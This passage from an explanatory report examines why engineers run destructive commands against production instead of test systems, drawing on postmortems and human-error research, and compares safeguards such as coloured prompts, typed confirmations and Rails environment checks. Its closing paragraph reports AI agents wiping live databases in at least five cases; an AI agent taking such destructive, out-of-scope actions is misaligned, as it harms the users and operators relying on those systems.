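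The developer didn't notice, and the symptoms were puzzling. Running load balancers didn't need the record for their basic work, so each one worked normally until the system tried to change it, and then performed badly. Customers could create and manage new load balancers but couldn't manage existing ones. The team spent the first couple of hours on these errors before it examined the damaged load balancers closely and found that data were missing. At the peak, 6.8% of running load balancers were affected, and customers couldn't modify the rest. The first attempt to recover the data took several hours and failed. AWS announced that the service was operating normally at 12:05 on Christmas Day, almost 24 hours after the deletion.

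This was probably a wrong-environment error, because a maintenance process accidentally run "against the production" data was presumably meant for other data. But the developer may not have meant to run the process at all, and AWS doesn't say which. AWS says it normally requires approval each time someone wants to reach production data, but a few developers on this service had standing access by mistake. It restored the approval rule and said the rule would have prevented the deletion.

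The evidence is weaker for the January 2023 outage at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The system that warns pilots and airports of potential hazards failed, and NPR (2023) reported that thousands of flights were grounded. After a preliminary review, the FAA (2023) said that contractors had unintentionally deleted files while correcting synchronisation between the live primary database and a backup.

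Although the setting was very similar to GitLab's in 2017, the FAA's statement doesn't establish that the contractors also confused the two databases. They might equally have deleted the wrong files on the right server, or the right files at the wrong time, so the outage can't count as a wrong-environment error. The agency said it had made the system more resilient but, as NPR noted, did not specify how.

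### The cases compared

Most of these engineers were doing something they or their colleagues did routinely, such as deleting a temporary cluster or running tests. The amount of harm varied much more than the type of mistake.

| Organisation and date | Intended target | What misdirected the command | Harm | Main change made or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hosting platform, 2016, in *Incident Report* | Development environment | Identical web page, probably in another tab | 46 minutes down; all applications deleted | No destructive programs in lasting environments |
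| Fibery, undated | Unfinished new cluster | Wrong entry selected in a list | About 2.5 hours down | Protection against deletion |
| Ministry of Justice, 2020 | Test cluster | Context set to the live cluster | Over 3 hours until fully restored | None listed |
| Spotify, by 2019, in Xia | Presumably a test cluster | Not stated | 3.25 hours to restore; no effect on listeners | Reviewed, automated changes and recovery practice |
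| GitHub, 2010 | Test database | Configuration error | Some recent changes possibly lost | Production unreachable from the test machine |
| University of Cambridge, 2019 | Test site | Changed default | About 22 hours of data lost from the live site, mostly recoverable elsewhere | No default; target typed twice |
| Resend, 2024, in Kinoshita | Probably a local database | Migration command pointed at production | About 12 hours down; 5 minutes of data lost | Safer local development and more recovery tests |
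| GitLab, 2022 | Local development environment | Tool's context changed to production | About 13 million failed requests | Read-only access by default, under consideration |
| Cloudflare, 2025, in Jones | Production | Omitted option; default was development | 67 minutes of failures; no data lost | Release tool that requires an environment |
| AWS, 2012 (probable case) | Not stated | Not stated; standing access made it possible | Almost 24 hours of disruption | Approval for each access |

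### What published postmortems leave out

The organisations that publish postmortems are not typical. Many sell software to engineers, who notice outages and expect an explanation. Others are public bodies. A small business that loses its only database has less reason to write a postmortem and may close before it can.

One such mistake is public only because the person who made it asked for help in a forum. In January 2026, grovertb (2026), a customer of the hosting company Railway, posted *URGENT* about 15 minutes after wiping a production database that held real users' data. The customer had run a command that resets a database from inside a different project, and their free plan didn't include automatic backups.

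Near misses are almost entirely absent from published accounts. An engineer who notices the wrong server name just before pressing Enter has no accident to report, and neither does one whose command fails because the account lacks permission. Yet these events would be the best evidence of which checks work. AWS said that its approval rule had prevented this sort of problem before, but it didn't say how often. The University of Cambridge could in principle count the restores that stopped because the two typed names differed, which would be better evidence of whether the check works than the absence of another accident.

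Nobody can work out an error rate from these reports either, because that would require the number of errors, including unpublished ones, and the number of opportunities to make one. A team that has had one accident in ten years has an error rate of roughly one in 10,000 deletions if it deletes 20 test environments a week, but one in 120 if it deletes one a month. Outsiders would see the same postmortem in both cases. For the same reason, the table can't show whether wrong settings cause more accidents than wrong sessions. Some kinds of accident may also be easier to explain in public, as a company may find it less embarrassing to describe a faulty default than an engineer who clicked on the wrong thing.

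Even a published account may leave out the details an outsider most needs. Under GitLab's template for incident reviews, a root cause can never be a person, and writers should describe the system and the context instead. This rule probably makes engineers more willing to report mistakes. But in its 2022 review, GitLab attributed the outage partly to "an unfortunate series of events" without describing what the engineer saw or believed. GitLab also left blank the template's question about whether earlier incidents had the same root cause.

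People who write postmortems also know the outcome, which affects the causes they pick out. The British hosting team blamed its identical deletion pages, which is plausible. But the team had regularly used those pages to delete development environments, and other teams presumably had similar pages and no accident. Finding out how much the pages contributed would require comparing teams that had them with teams that didn't, and a collection of accidents contains only the teams where something went wrong.

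## Why do competent engineers mistake one system for another?

Few of these accidents happened because the engineer lacked skill. Peterse knew how to rebuild a replica, and Cloudflare's engineers knew how to replace a credential. A better explanation, from psychologists who study everyday errors, is that practice lets people carry out a familiar task without watching every step. Postmortems seldom record what the engineer saw or believed, so applying this theory to a particular accident involves some guesswork.

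### Slips and mistakes

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Norman, a psychologist, examined about 1,000 incidents, most of them from other researchers' collections and accident reports. In one, somebody put the lid of a sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. People who make slips have the right goal but carry it out wrongly. Norman did not cover errors in choosing a goal or reasoning about a problem. The psychologist James Reason calls those errors mistakes, meaning that the person does what they meant to do but the plan is wrong.

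GitLab's 2017 accident involved both a mistake and a slip. Peterse mistakenly thought the data directory was making pg_basebackup fail, when the program was only waiting. He then slipped by running the deletion on db1 instead of db2, as he had intended. Knowing more about PostgreSQL could have prevented the mistake, but it would not have helped him tell the two servers apart.

In Norman's model, an intention such as driving home activates many smaller, well-practised routines. Each routine has a level of activation and a set of conditions that trigger it. A routine can start even if the situation only partly matches its conditions, and a strongly activated routine needs less of a match. A skilled person therefore needs to pay attention only at a few critical points. Norman gives the example of a driver who means to visit a fish shop just off the usual route home. If the intention to turn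 off is too weak at the junction, the driver follows the usual route and gets home without having bought the fish.

An experienced engineer probably deletes a data directory in much the same way. After deciding to clear the replica, the engineer can type the commands with little thought. The choice of window is the critical point, because a window on db1 looks enough like one on db2 to set off the same routine. Norman built this model from anecdotes and acknowledged that many slips fit several of his categories. The model can explain how a competent person might delete the wrong directory, but it can't predict how often that should happen.

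### Misjudging the mode or the object

A mode error is a slip in which someone misjudges a system's state and does what would be right in a different state. The name comes from early text editors, where the same keys either entered text or gave commands. According to Norman, anyone who tried to type the word "edit" while in command mode in one experimental editor would delete the entire manuscript and then lose the ability to undo the deletion.

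The Ministry of Justice's accident of September 2020 fits this description well. The Kubernetes context was the mode, and the script would have been right to run in a different context. The ministry recorded which context was set but not which one the engineer thought was set, so the false belief is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

*Brace Yourself for These 9 Database Horror Stories*, a collection of readers' worst experiences published by the database consultancy Brent Ozar Unlimited, includes a reader who tried to shut down a laptop in a hurry to join colleagues singing "Happy Birthday". The reader had momentarily forgotten that the screen was showing a full-screen remote connection to a production server. The shutdown command went to the server instead of the laptop, and the reader had to go to the server room.

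*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, argues that a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the current mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the problem among airline pilots and warned that more autonomous equipment creates new kinds of mode error. GitLab's outage in November 2022 may be an example from software. If the engineer's tool switched to production by itself, the engineer was right about which system it was connected to until the switch.

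People can also slip because their idea of the object they want is too vague to distinguish it from others. Norman calls this a description error, and the sugar-bowl lid is an example. The Fibery developer who chose production from a list of stacks may have made the same error, since a plan like "select the cluster and delete it" fits every entry in the list. He may equally have had the wrong name in mind.

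Haber and Bailey saw a similar error at a company that managed databases for its clients, and they describe it in *Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies*. An administrator needed to stop one database process and looked up its number in a terminal window. Each entry in the list wrapped over several lines, and she took the number from the wrong line and stopped the wrong process. She was usually careful about names. The database had 25,000 tables with eight-letter names, many of them similar, and she always copied a name instead of typing it, which prevents typing errors but doesn't prevent copying from the wrong place.

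Cloudflare's accident in March 2025 began with a slip, followed by a mistake. The engineers left out the option that named production, and Norman classifies skipped steps as slips. They later deleted the old credentials intentionally, mistakenly believing that production had the new ones. Asking them to confirm the deletion would probably have achieved little, because they were sure it was right.

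### A row count and a reset script

People notice a slip only when what happens differs from what they expect. One of Norman's subjects poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and discovered the error only when she wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice. An engineer on the wrong system has the same difficulty noticing the mistake if that system responds just as the right one would.

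Gordon, another of Brent Ozar Unlimited's readers, described how this can happen in ordinary work. Early in his career, he was developing software that used an Oracle database. To reset his test data, he had written a script that deleted the contents of several tables and ended with a "commit", which makes changes permanent. After he demonstrated a new feature, the company's executives asked how much data it would affect in production. Gordon switched his settings to the production database and counted the rows.

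He then ran the script to reset his test database. It took so long that he wondered why, and he realised that he was still connected to production. He shut down his computer. The database could still discard the deletions if the script had not committed them, so he spent the next 30 minutes counting production rows to convince himself that he had stopped it in time.

Each step made sense by itself. He needed production data to answer the executives' question, and counting rows can't damage anything. The script was also correct, and he had presumably run it many times. But the setting he had changed for the row count stayed changed after he finished. Nothing about finishing a count prompts a person to switch back, and he knew the next task well enough to do it without checking.

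He noticed the mistake only because the script took longer than expected, presumably since production held far more data than the test database. If production had been smaller, the script might have reached the commit before he became suspicious. It also helped that the script didn't commit after each table, which would have made the first deletions permanent.

Gordon told the story from memory, and the consultancy chose it partly because it was funny. But he explains why he had connected to production and what made him notice, which most of the formal postmortems leave out.

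### What researchers saw operators do

*Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, 2004) describes field studies in which pairs of researchers followed database and web administrators at large American service centres for three to five days at a time, recording nearly 200 hours of video. During a lull in a complex and critical task, one database administrator asked a colleague to go to another office and carry out a simple procedure on a test system, for fear of mixing up the two tasks and typing a command into the wrong console. One group joked that it had a standing award for whoever had most recently made that error.

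Multitasking caused little trouble when the tasks were largely unrelated, such as updating documentation while occasionally checking a long-running job. The risk came from similar tasks. In one case an administrator entered the command for the wrong type of backup while discussing a related subject. USENIX's *System Administrators in the Wild!*, the text of a later talk about the same research, explains that she was preparing one backup for that day, while customers were still using the database, and another for the next day, when it would be offline. The two commands differed by a single character. She had scheduled the command for later, so she had time to correct it.

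She had the right database but the wrong command, so this was not a wrong-environment error. But the circumstances resemble Peterse's evening on two database servers, and they suggest why command-line tools can make confusing two systems more likely. Administrators told Barrett and colleagues that they liked these tools partly because they could keep several sessions open and switch between them quickly. Quick switching helps with complicated work, but each switch is another chance to end up in the wrong session.

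Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004) recorded mistakes more systematically in a laboratory study, *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*. They built an auction service modelled on eBay, simulated its customer traffic, and asked 21 volunteers to maintain or repair it. They classed eleven volunteers as novices, five as intermediate and five as experts. A program recorded every command. In 43 experiments the volunteers made 42 mistakes, and 19 of these reduced the service's capacity to handle requests. Incorrect settings accounted for 24 mistakes and incorrect restarts for 14.

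The closest thing to a wrong-environment error involved Apache, the program that served the web pages. The web servers had two copies of it, and the researchers describe four occasions when a volunteer started the wrong one. In one case, the volunteer had just edited the other copy's settings. In another, the whole auction service became unavailable, and the volunteer took ten minutes to find and fix the problem. None of the experts made this mistake, but they made others in a large share of their experiments. They also did most of the hardest tasks, so the study doesn't show that experience makes no difference. The researchers also didn't design the study to measure how often operators make mistakes.

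Their results are more relevant to wrong diagnoses. In one task, the researchers corrupted a web server's settings and then crashed it. All eight volunteers who tried to repair it, including two experts, made mistakes, most of which made the problem worse. Some changed settings all over the system because they took the advice in error messages literally. Peterse was in a similar position when he guessed why pg_basebackup seemed stuck. A wrong diagnosis leads people to run extra commands, any of which they could run on the wrong machine.

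However, most operator errors in the records of three large internet services arose during normal maintenance, and only a few while someone was fixing another problem. Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) studied these records in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, covering three to seven months for each service and later adding five months for one of them. Engineers may spend far more time on maintenance, so these figures don't show which activity is riskier per hour.

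Operator error was the largest cause of failures that users could notice at two of the three services. Nagaraja and colleagues put its share across the three at 19% to 36%. Hardware and software failed more often than operators did, but spare components usually hid those failures from users. Spares gave less protection against operators' mistakes, because operators tended to change files that affected all or much of the service.

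During the research, one of the services lost the database in which it recorded its problems. The tape backup had not run for a year and a half, and the staff left it broken because a second machine received a copy every night. One night the disk holding the original failed, leaving the only copy on the second machine. Later that evening, before anyone had noticed the failure, an operator wiped and reinstalled that machine.

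This operator wiped the intended machine without knowing that its role had changed. Oppenheimer and colleagues asked whether this was an operator error and decided that it was, though an understandable one. They pointed out that systems designed to hide failures can also keep operators from learning that their margin of safety is gone.

None of these studies counted wrong-environment errors, and all are about twenty years old. More recent postmortems, such as the Ministry of Justice's, suggest the problem has spread to newer tools.

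### Carelessness or design?

An engineer told NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, that after an outage affected an important customer, managers had declared human errors "unacceptable" and said they would eliminate them completely. Someone replied that the only way to do that was never to change anything.

Reason (2000) names the two sides of this argument in *Human error*, a medical journal article. The "person approach" blames individuals for forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness. The "system approach" looks at people's working conditions and tries to build defences against their errors. Reason objects that the person approach separates an unsafe act from its setting.

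There is some reason to blame carelessness. Peterse's prompt showed db1, and the namespace that 2i2c's engineer deleted was labelled "prod". Anyone who read either label and thought about it would have had good reason to stop. Engineers with access to production also know that a wrong command can do great harm, and their employers can reasonably expect them to check.

But engineers are told to be careful at a step that, if Norman is right, they have practiced so much that they almost never need to pay attention to it. Someone who has deleted hundreds of test environments has seen hundreds of labels that matched what they expected. The careful administrators in Barrett's study didn't rely on concentrating harder. One of them had another person do the second task in another room, which made the error impossible during the critical task.

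If carelessness were the main cause, a few careless people should account for most of the errors. The published cases can't test this properly, but two details count against carelessness as the main cause. Cloudflare's team left out the same option again during the outage, when everyone had reason to be alert, which suggests that the default made the mistake easy to make. An award for the latest person to type into the wrong console also suggests that different people in the group made the mistake, though this is weak evidence because the award was a joke.

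In a 2013 message to NANOG, the network engineer Saku Ytti observed that people tend to see their own mistakes as unavoidable and other people's as stupidity. Ytti added that engineers often design only against broken hardware, in ways that make software faults and operator errors more likely. A database replica, for example, protects against a failed disk but also gives engineers a second server to confuse with the first.

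### Hindsight and blameless reviews

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something ended, that the people involved should have seen it coming. The "db1" on Peterse's screen stands out to someone reading about GitLab's accident, but Peterse had been looking at that prompt for part of the evening while doing work that belonged on db1, so seeing it was not in itself a warning.

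*Perspectives on Human Error* describes how this sort of judgement affects investigations in fields from aviation to medicine. After a failure, people tend to blame unreliable individuals for undermining a system that otherwise worked as designed, and then tend to stop looking for causes. GitLab's later rule that a root cause can never be a person is meant to prevent this. Under such a rule, investigators can't stop at "he typed it in the wrong window" and have to ask why that window was easy to mistake for the right one.

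A review can also move too quickly past the engineer's mistake, as GitLab's "5 Whys" did in 2017. Investigators may avoid asking why someone confused two systems because the question sounds like an accusation. But they can ask what was on the screen and what the engineer expected to happen without assigning blame, and they need the answers to tell a mode error from a description error.

It helps to ask engineers about a mistake soon after they make it. Norman's own collection included only slips that someone had written down immediately, and he tried to learn what the person had been thinking and how they discovered the slip. Haber and Bailey found that administrators' accounts of their work didn't always match video of it, which is a reason to keep a record of commands as well.

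GitLab publicly defended its treatment of Peterse. It had called him "team-member-1" during the incident, and readers wrote to ask how he was. In March 2017, GitLab replied that he was doing very well and had become a senior developer. He had qualified for the promotion just before the accident, and the company saw no reason to change its decision. It argued that the people who make the most mistakes often do the most work, and that employees could not be transparent if they feared admitting mistakes.

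The first argument is plausible, since someone who never touches production can't delete it, though GitLab gave no figures. Peterse's prompt admission to his colleagues gives the second some support, since a more frightened engineer might first have tried to repair the damage alone. But GitLab was also reassuring its customers and staff after an embarrassing loss, and one engineer's honesty doesn't prove that the policy caused it.

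Critics worry that if no person can be a cause, nobody will be held accountable. A Brent Ozar Unlimited reader recalled someone who brought an airport to a halt by doing something in production that he thought he was doing in development. "We did miss the guy who did it," the reader added, which implies that he lost his job. Ozar said he liked the idea of blameless reviews but understood why most organisations find them hard to adopt.

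Punishment can't deter a slip directly, because nobody chooses to make one. It might still lead people to check more often, since checking is a choice. But it also gives them a reason to hide errors and near misses, which an organisation needs to hear about. None of the cases here lets us compare organisations that punish such errors with similar ones that don't, so the size of either effect is unknown.

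Reason argues for a "just culture", in which people agree on which acts deserve blame and which don't. This is less forgiving than the word "blameless" suggests. Typing into the wrong window would normally be blameless, but knowingly switching off a required check to save time would be much harder to excuse, even if it did no damage.

Blame can also fall on people other than the one who typed the command. Another of the consultancy's readers described a developer, one of the best on the team, who emptied a production table thinking he was in the test system. He had been about to reload the table's 900 million rows. The database administrators took the blame because they had let a developer use such a powerful command. He kept his job and his access to production but lost permission to empty tables.

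## Which safeguards were adopted, and do they work?

After these accidents, some organisations made small changes, such as taking away one developer's permission to empty tables. Others have made production look different on the screen, required engineers to name the system they are changing, blocked routes to production, and kept backups. Hardly any have published figures on whether these measures worked. The best evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to warnings, a laboratory test with server operators, and a few accidents that happened while a safeguard was in place.

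### Prompts and colours

The easiest safeguard is to show engineers more clearly which system they are on. GitLab proposed a red prompt for production and a yellow one for staging, and the British hosting team considered changing the look of its deletion pages. These changes don't block commands or slow anyone down, so they work only if the engineer notices them.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested how much people notice after many repetitions. They paid online workers to dismiss the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. One line in the box counted the boxes dismissed so far, then changed to an instruction to press "No", which would end the task early on full pay. Only 14% of people pressed "No" the first time they saw the instruction, and 15% did when the line was highlighted in yellow on black. These groups had dismissed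 more boxes than the others because nothing slowed them down, but even after only 22 boxes, just 20% of people shown the highlighted line pressed "No".

The highlighting was the same on every server, so it didn't help people tell them apart. A prompt that is red only in production does, and it should help someone who works mostly in staging and rarely sees red. It should help less when an engineer works in production all day and always sees red.

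Habits like this can also form slowly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, asked students to install and rate phone apps for 15 weekdays, and told them to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. The students first had to pass a quiz on these permissions. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At first they refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%.

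The study covered 102 students installing apps, so its percentages are weak evidence about engineers deleting databases. But an engineer sees a prompt before every command, far more often than the students saw a warning. Varying the prompt's appearance is hardly an option, because its colour has to keep the same meaning.

### Typing the name of the target

A stronger check makes the engineer name the system the command is for. *Molly-Guard* (2025) is a blog post by an engineer who switched off a main server instead of a virtual machine, and then installed a small Linux program called molly-guard. The program intercepts commands that shut down or restart a machine. If the engineer has logged in remotely, it asks for the machine's name and cancels the command if the answer is wrong.

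Requiring engineers to type the machine's name can work even when they aren't paying attention, unlike a coloured prompt. An engineer who believes the window is connected to the test machine will type that machine's name, and the program will detect the mismatch. The University of Cambridge's restore process similarly requires engineers to type the target's name a second time.

The check is weaker if the engineer copies the name from the prompt. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested a similar task, in which people had to retype a line of text in a dialog box before they could continue and couldn't paste it. When a new instruction first appeared in the box, about 74% followed it, compared with 14% for a plain box. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied the number of repetitions. More repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third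 in plain boxes, but made no difference with two designs that forced people to interact with the text.

These results favour typed confirmation, but the experiments didn't allow pasting, which terminals normally do. People can also read a name correctly and still carry on. In another of the 2013 experiments, a website offered software from a publisher called "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain dialog box, 53 of 87 people installed it. When people had to type the publisher's name first, 31 of 96 installed it, and 23 of those 31 could pick out the misspelt name afterwards.

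Requiring engineers to name the target might have helped at Cloudflare in 2025 when they left out the option for production, but not when they deleted the old credentials.

Debian's *molly-guard* manual lists commands for shutting down, restarting and suspending a machine, but none for deleting files or databases, so the program would not have stopped GitLab's "rm". According to Launchpad's *Binary package “molly-guard” in ubuntu trusty*, molly-guard also lets commands through without asking for confirmation when a script runs them or someone types them at the machine itself.

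Redpill Linpro (2015) describes another gap, which involves "screen", a program that keeps terminal sessions running so engineers can return to them. When an engineer reconnects to such a session, molly-guard doesn't detect a remote login, so it doesn't ask for the server's name. An administrator can set it to always ask, but has to know about the problem first. People with many long-running sessions probably need the check most, but they are also the most likely not to get it.

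### A label inside the database

Before running a destructive task, the programming framework Ruby on Rails checks a label stored in the database itself, so the check doesn't depend on what the engineer sees or types. The label is the name of an environment, such as "production", and Rails saves it in a table when someone changes the database's structure. According to Rails's published code, the task stops if the label is on a list of protected environments or differs from the environment in which the command is running.

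BigBinary gives the example of a programmer whose development settings mistakenly point to the production database. When the programmer runs a command that would replace the database's contents, Rails stops it. The label marking the database as production is stored in the database itself, so Rails reads it even when the settings contain the wrong address. This check could stop a test suite like GitHub's in 2010.

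Some programmers disliked having an extra table in every database. *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases* suggested comparing the connection's settings with those listed for production and asking "do you want to continue?" if they matched. This seems weaker than the extra table, because a program can make the comparison only if it has production's correct settings, and people who see a yes-or-no question often enough learn to answer yes.

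The label also causes false alarms. When engineers copy all of production into a staging database, they copy the label too, so Rails may block a reset of the staging database. Red Hat documents an upgrade of its Satellite software that failed because an ordinary step triggered the check. According to the error message, users who are sure they want to continue can rerun the same command with DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK=1. This override is useful during a legitimate upgrade, but people who need it regularly may come to add it without thinking, even when they are about to reset a real production database.

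### Removing the path to production

A test system that cannot connect to production cannot damage it, even if an engineer fails to notice a mistake. After the 2010 accident, GitHub decided to block its test machine from connecting to production machines. The British hosting team decided to remove destructive programs from every environment meant to last.

DigitalOcean, a company that rents out virtual servers, lost its primary database in 2017. According to its *Update on the April 5th, 2017 Outage* (2017), an engineer's configuration error gave production credentials to an automated testing process, which deleted the database. Customers' existing servers kept running, but nobody could create new ones or manage those they had. The company said it would drastically reduce access to the primary database for certain actions.

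The programmer who wrote the Rails check also argued for this approach, writing in *Suggestion for a new Rails environment*, a forum discussion, that a staging application doesn't need production credentials. The Rails check makes it very unlikely that such an application will drop the production database, but the application could still damage any other production system it has credentials for, such as a separate store of temporary data.

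Separating test and production credentials is probably the strongest protection against automated programs, though none of these organisations has reported how many commands it stopped. It protects much less against mistakes by engineers who need access to both systems, as Peterse did to db1 and db2. A single configuration error can also undo the separation, as it did at DigitalOcean, where the test process had presumably once had the right credentials.

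### Checking changes before they go live

Nagaraja and colleagues tried a less drastic form of separation on their model auction service, in the same 2004 study that recorded operators' mistakes. An operator takes a component, such as a web server, out of the live service and works on it behind a network barrier. Software then sends the component copies of customers' requests, either recorded or live, and compares its replies with those of a server known to work. If the replies match, the operator returns the component to service without changing its settings again.

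The researchers scripted the mistakes from their earlier experiments and replayed them. They could reproduce 40 of the 42, and the method caught 26 of these. They also counted the two they could not reproduce as caught, because these resembled mistakes the method had detected, for a total of 28, or two-thirds. They estimated that testing on a separate copy of the service would have caught only 17. After such a test, operators still have to change some settings by hand on the live system, where they can make new mistakes.

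The lower figure depends on the researchers' assumptions about which mistakes people would repeat, and they were comparing their own method with a rival one. They also ran a trial with seven students, who made nine mistakes in eight experiments. The method caught six. Of the three it missed, two would have caused trouble only later, and one affected files that the prototype didn't check.

The researchers estimated that separate testing would have caught every case in which an operator started the wrong copy of Apache, the mistake in their study that most resembles a wrong-environment error. But neither method helps an engineer who types a command into a live server while believing it is the isolated one, because the command never goes through the check. The researchers also acknowledged that copying a large database's contents might require taking it out of service, so the method suits web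 servers better than databases.

### Making the loss recoverable

The remaining safeguards are meant for when somebody does run the wrong command. One is delayed deletion, in which software hides an item for a while before erasing it. The GitLab employee whose account was removed by mistake asked for such a delay. Delayed deletion protects against deletions made through the software's own controls, but "rm" and direct database commands bypass it.

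A delayed replica lets engineers recover data deleted from the primary. It receives the primary's log of changes but waits before applying them, so engineers can stop it before it reaches the deletion and copy the data out. GitLab keeps a replica eight hours behind production, according to its *Deleted Project Restoration*. In one incident, a user deleted a label from one of the company's main projects, which also removed it from every issue and merge request that carried it. Engineers used a delayed replica to recover the label and the record of where it had been applied in under 90 minutes (GitLab, 2019).

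An ordinary replica protects against the deletion of the primary server's database files, because replication copies only changes made through the database. At GitLab in 2017, the replica, db2, would have kept its data when an engineer ran "rm" on the primary, db1, if engineers hadn't already emptied db2. An ordinary replica doesn't protect against a test suite that drops the primary's tables, because it will drop its own copies almost immediately.

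A delayed replica helps only if engineers notice the loss before the delay runs out. An eight-hour delay is long enough to catch the deletion of a primary database, which sets off alarms within minutes, but may be too short to catch a few missing records. AWS, which offers delayed replicas as a service, describes them as an "undo buffer" that complements backups but doesn't replace them.

A system that holds no unique data may not need a backup if a program can rebuild it. In May 2024, a GitLab employee's clean-up script accidentally deleted the live version of the company's online handbook. A colleague noticed the broken site and connected it with the employee's unfinished script, which was visible to other staff (GitLab, 2024). The employee republished the handbook, which was down for about ten minutes. In the conference talk *We accidentally deleted production*, Keates describes how one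 person's small change emptied an entire production environment within minutes. The deletion had little effect on the business, which Keates attributes partly to how the company had set up its systems.

Rebuilding isn't always that quick. The Ministry of Justice's team re-created the missing machines in 16 minutes after its accident in February 2020. Fifteen months later, a member of the same team ran `terraform destroy` against the same cluster, thinking it was a test cluster. The Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2021-05-10* (2021) states that the person realised the mistake immediately. This time the team had to re-create the cluster itself and ran into a problem with a security certificate, so the repair took 4 hours and 33 minutes. Meanwhile, users of the platform couldn't change their settings or cloud resources.

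GitLab times each procedure during its recovery drills. Carrying out a recovery is the only way to know how long it takes. GitLab's daily restore tests would have exposed the empty backup folder of 2017 long before anyone needed a backup.

### DigitalOcean and GitLab compared

DigitalOcean lost its primary database nine weeks after GitLab lost most of its own. Within three minutes of the first alerts, DigitalOcean's engineers had confirmed that the database was gone, and within ten they had begun to recover it from a time-delayed replica. They restored everything in 4 hours and 56 minutes and lost no data. GitLab was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost about six hours of changes.

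Both companies discovered the deletion quickly. Peterse, at GitLab, knew within seconds, sooner than DigitalOcean did. Their recoveries differed because DigitalOcean had a complete copy that the deletion had not yet reached, while GitLab had only a staging copy that happened to be six hours old.

DigitalOcean had a good copy of its data, but its engineers spent most of the outage moving it. They took 79 minutes to back up the delayed replica, 41 to copy the backup to the primary and 57 to load it. Restoring the other replicas took almost two more hours. The company did not say why it copied the delayed replica instead of connecting the service to it directly, though copying it kept the original intact in case the restoration failed. It planned faster network connections and hardware to shorten future recoveries.

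The comparison can't show how much of the 13-hour difference came from the delayed replica, because DigitalOcean didn't publish the size of its database and GitLab's disks were unusually slow. The difference in lost data is easier to explain, because a delayed replica's log normally holds recent changes that haven't been applied yet, and engineers can apply them up to the moment before the deletion. GitLab had no record like this of the changes made after its staging copy.

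A delayed replica might not have saved GitLab's data either. If it had received its changes directly from db1, it could have fallen behind during the surge of spam, as db2 did, and needed rebuilding too. GitLab's present setup avoids this by keeping a separate archive of the log of changes.

### The safeguards against each route

A safeguard that works when someone is in the wrong session may be useless when a setting is wrong. The table compares the safeguards for each of the three ways the error happens.

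| Safeguard | Wrong session | Wrong setting or default | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured prompt | Helps if the systems have different colours and the engineer looks | No help, because the prompt shows the machine and not the address in the settings | No help, because the label "test" is accurate |
| Typed machine name, as in molly-guard | Stops the commands it covers | No help, because the engineer is on the intended machine | No help |
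| Typed target, as at the University of Cambridge | Helps if the process asks every time | Catches a wrong name, but not a wrong address behind the right name | No help |
| Label in the database, as in Rails | Stops commands run through Rails | Stops commands run through Rails | Unreliable, because the label may come from either use |
| Separate networks and credentials | No help to people who need both systems | Strong, because the command fails | Helps only if production can't use test systems either |
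| Delayed replica and tested backups | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Help only if they cover the "test" resource |

None of these safeguards works well for shared resources. Organisations usually separate systems to keep tests away from production, but a live service can still depend on a test system if production can reach it. If Fibery's licence service had been unable to reach the testing cluster, its developers would have found the dependency when they built the service, instead of at two in the morning. Backups also tend to fail here, because people have little reason to back up something they call a test system.

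### The case against heavy restrictions

Every check also interrupts people who are doing the right thing. *Stub Protected Environments*, an add-on listed on The Ruby Toolbox, was written solely to switch off the Rails check, which its developers called "extremely obtrusive" and bad for productivity. If engineers remove a safeguard because it annoys them, their organisation may wrongly believe it is still protected.

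Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether having to type a confirmation also deters people from agreeing to harmless requests. In one experiment, an online game asked permission to store a website cookie. With a plain dialog box, 47 of 82 people agreed, but only 7 of 30 did when they had to type out the permission first. The second group was small, and typing made little difference to harmless requests in an experiment that involved installing software. People at work also can't abandon a task as easily as someone trying out a game, so they are more likely to look for a way round the check.

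Nagaraja and colleagues' method of checking changes before they go live used an extra 24 to 39% of a live server's processor capacity, which they reduced to between 13 and 22% by copying less of the traffic. One student in the trial spent 35 minutes trying to configure a web server that kept failing the check, then gave up. The check correctly kept a faulty server away from customers but gave the student too little help in finding the fault.

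The more serious objection is that restricting changes to production can block emergency repairs. To repair a replica, GitLab's engineers had to change settings on the primary and restart it. DigitalOcean's engineers had to load an entire database onto their primary. Restoring a backup can overwrite production data, so a rule that prevents anyone from overwriting it would also prevent the repair. Requiring engineers to wait for permission during an outage would also prolong it for users.

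Giving permanent access to everyone who might be needed is risky too, as the 2012 deletion at AWS showed. AWS's rule of approving each access request is a reasonable compromise if someone can always give approval quickly. An organisation would have to test the approval process in its recovery drills, because an emergency procedure that nobody has used may be no more reliable than GitLab's untested backups.

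GitLab's decision not to restrict its production engineers' commands makes sense because they may have to repair the database at night. That reason is a much weaker argument for giving production credentials to a test process, which never has to repair anything. GitHub and DigitalOcean both lost databases to automated tests, and in both cases blocking the tests' access to production would have had almost no effect on engineers' ability to respond to an emergency.

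## Have AI agents made the same mistake?

The automated tests at GitHub and DigitalOcean destroyed production databases by running fixed steps with settings that people had chosen. An AI agent, by contrast, is a program in which a language model chooses a command, runs it, reads the result and then chooses the next one, often with the same access as the person who started the agent. It can therefore pick the wrong system by itself, as an engineer can. In at least five published cases since 2025, agents have wiped live databases during work that should not have deleted anything in production.

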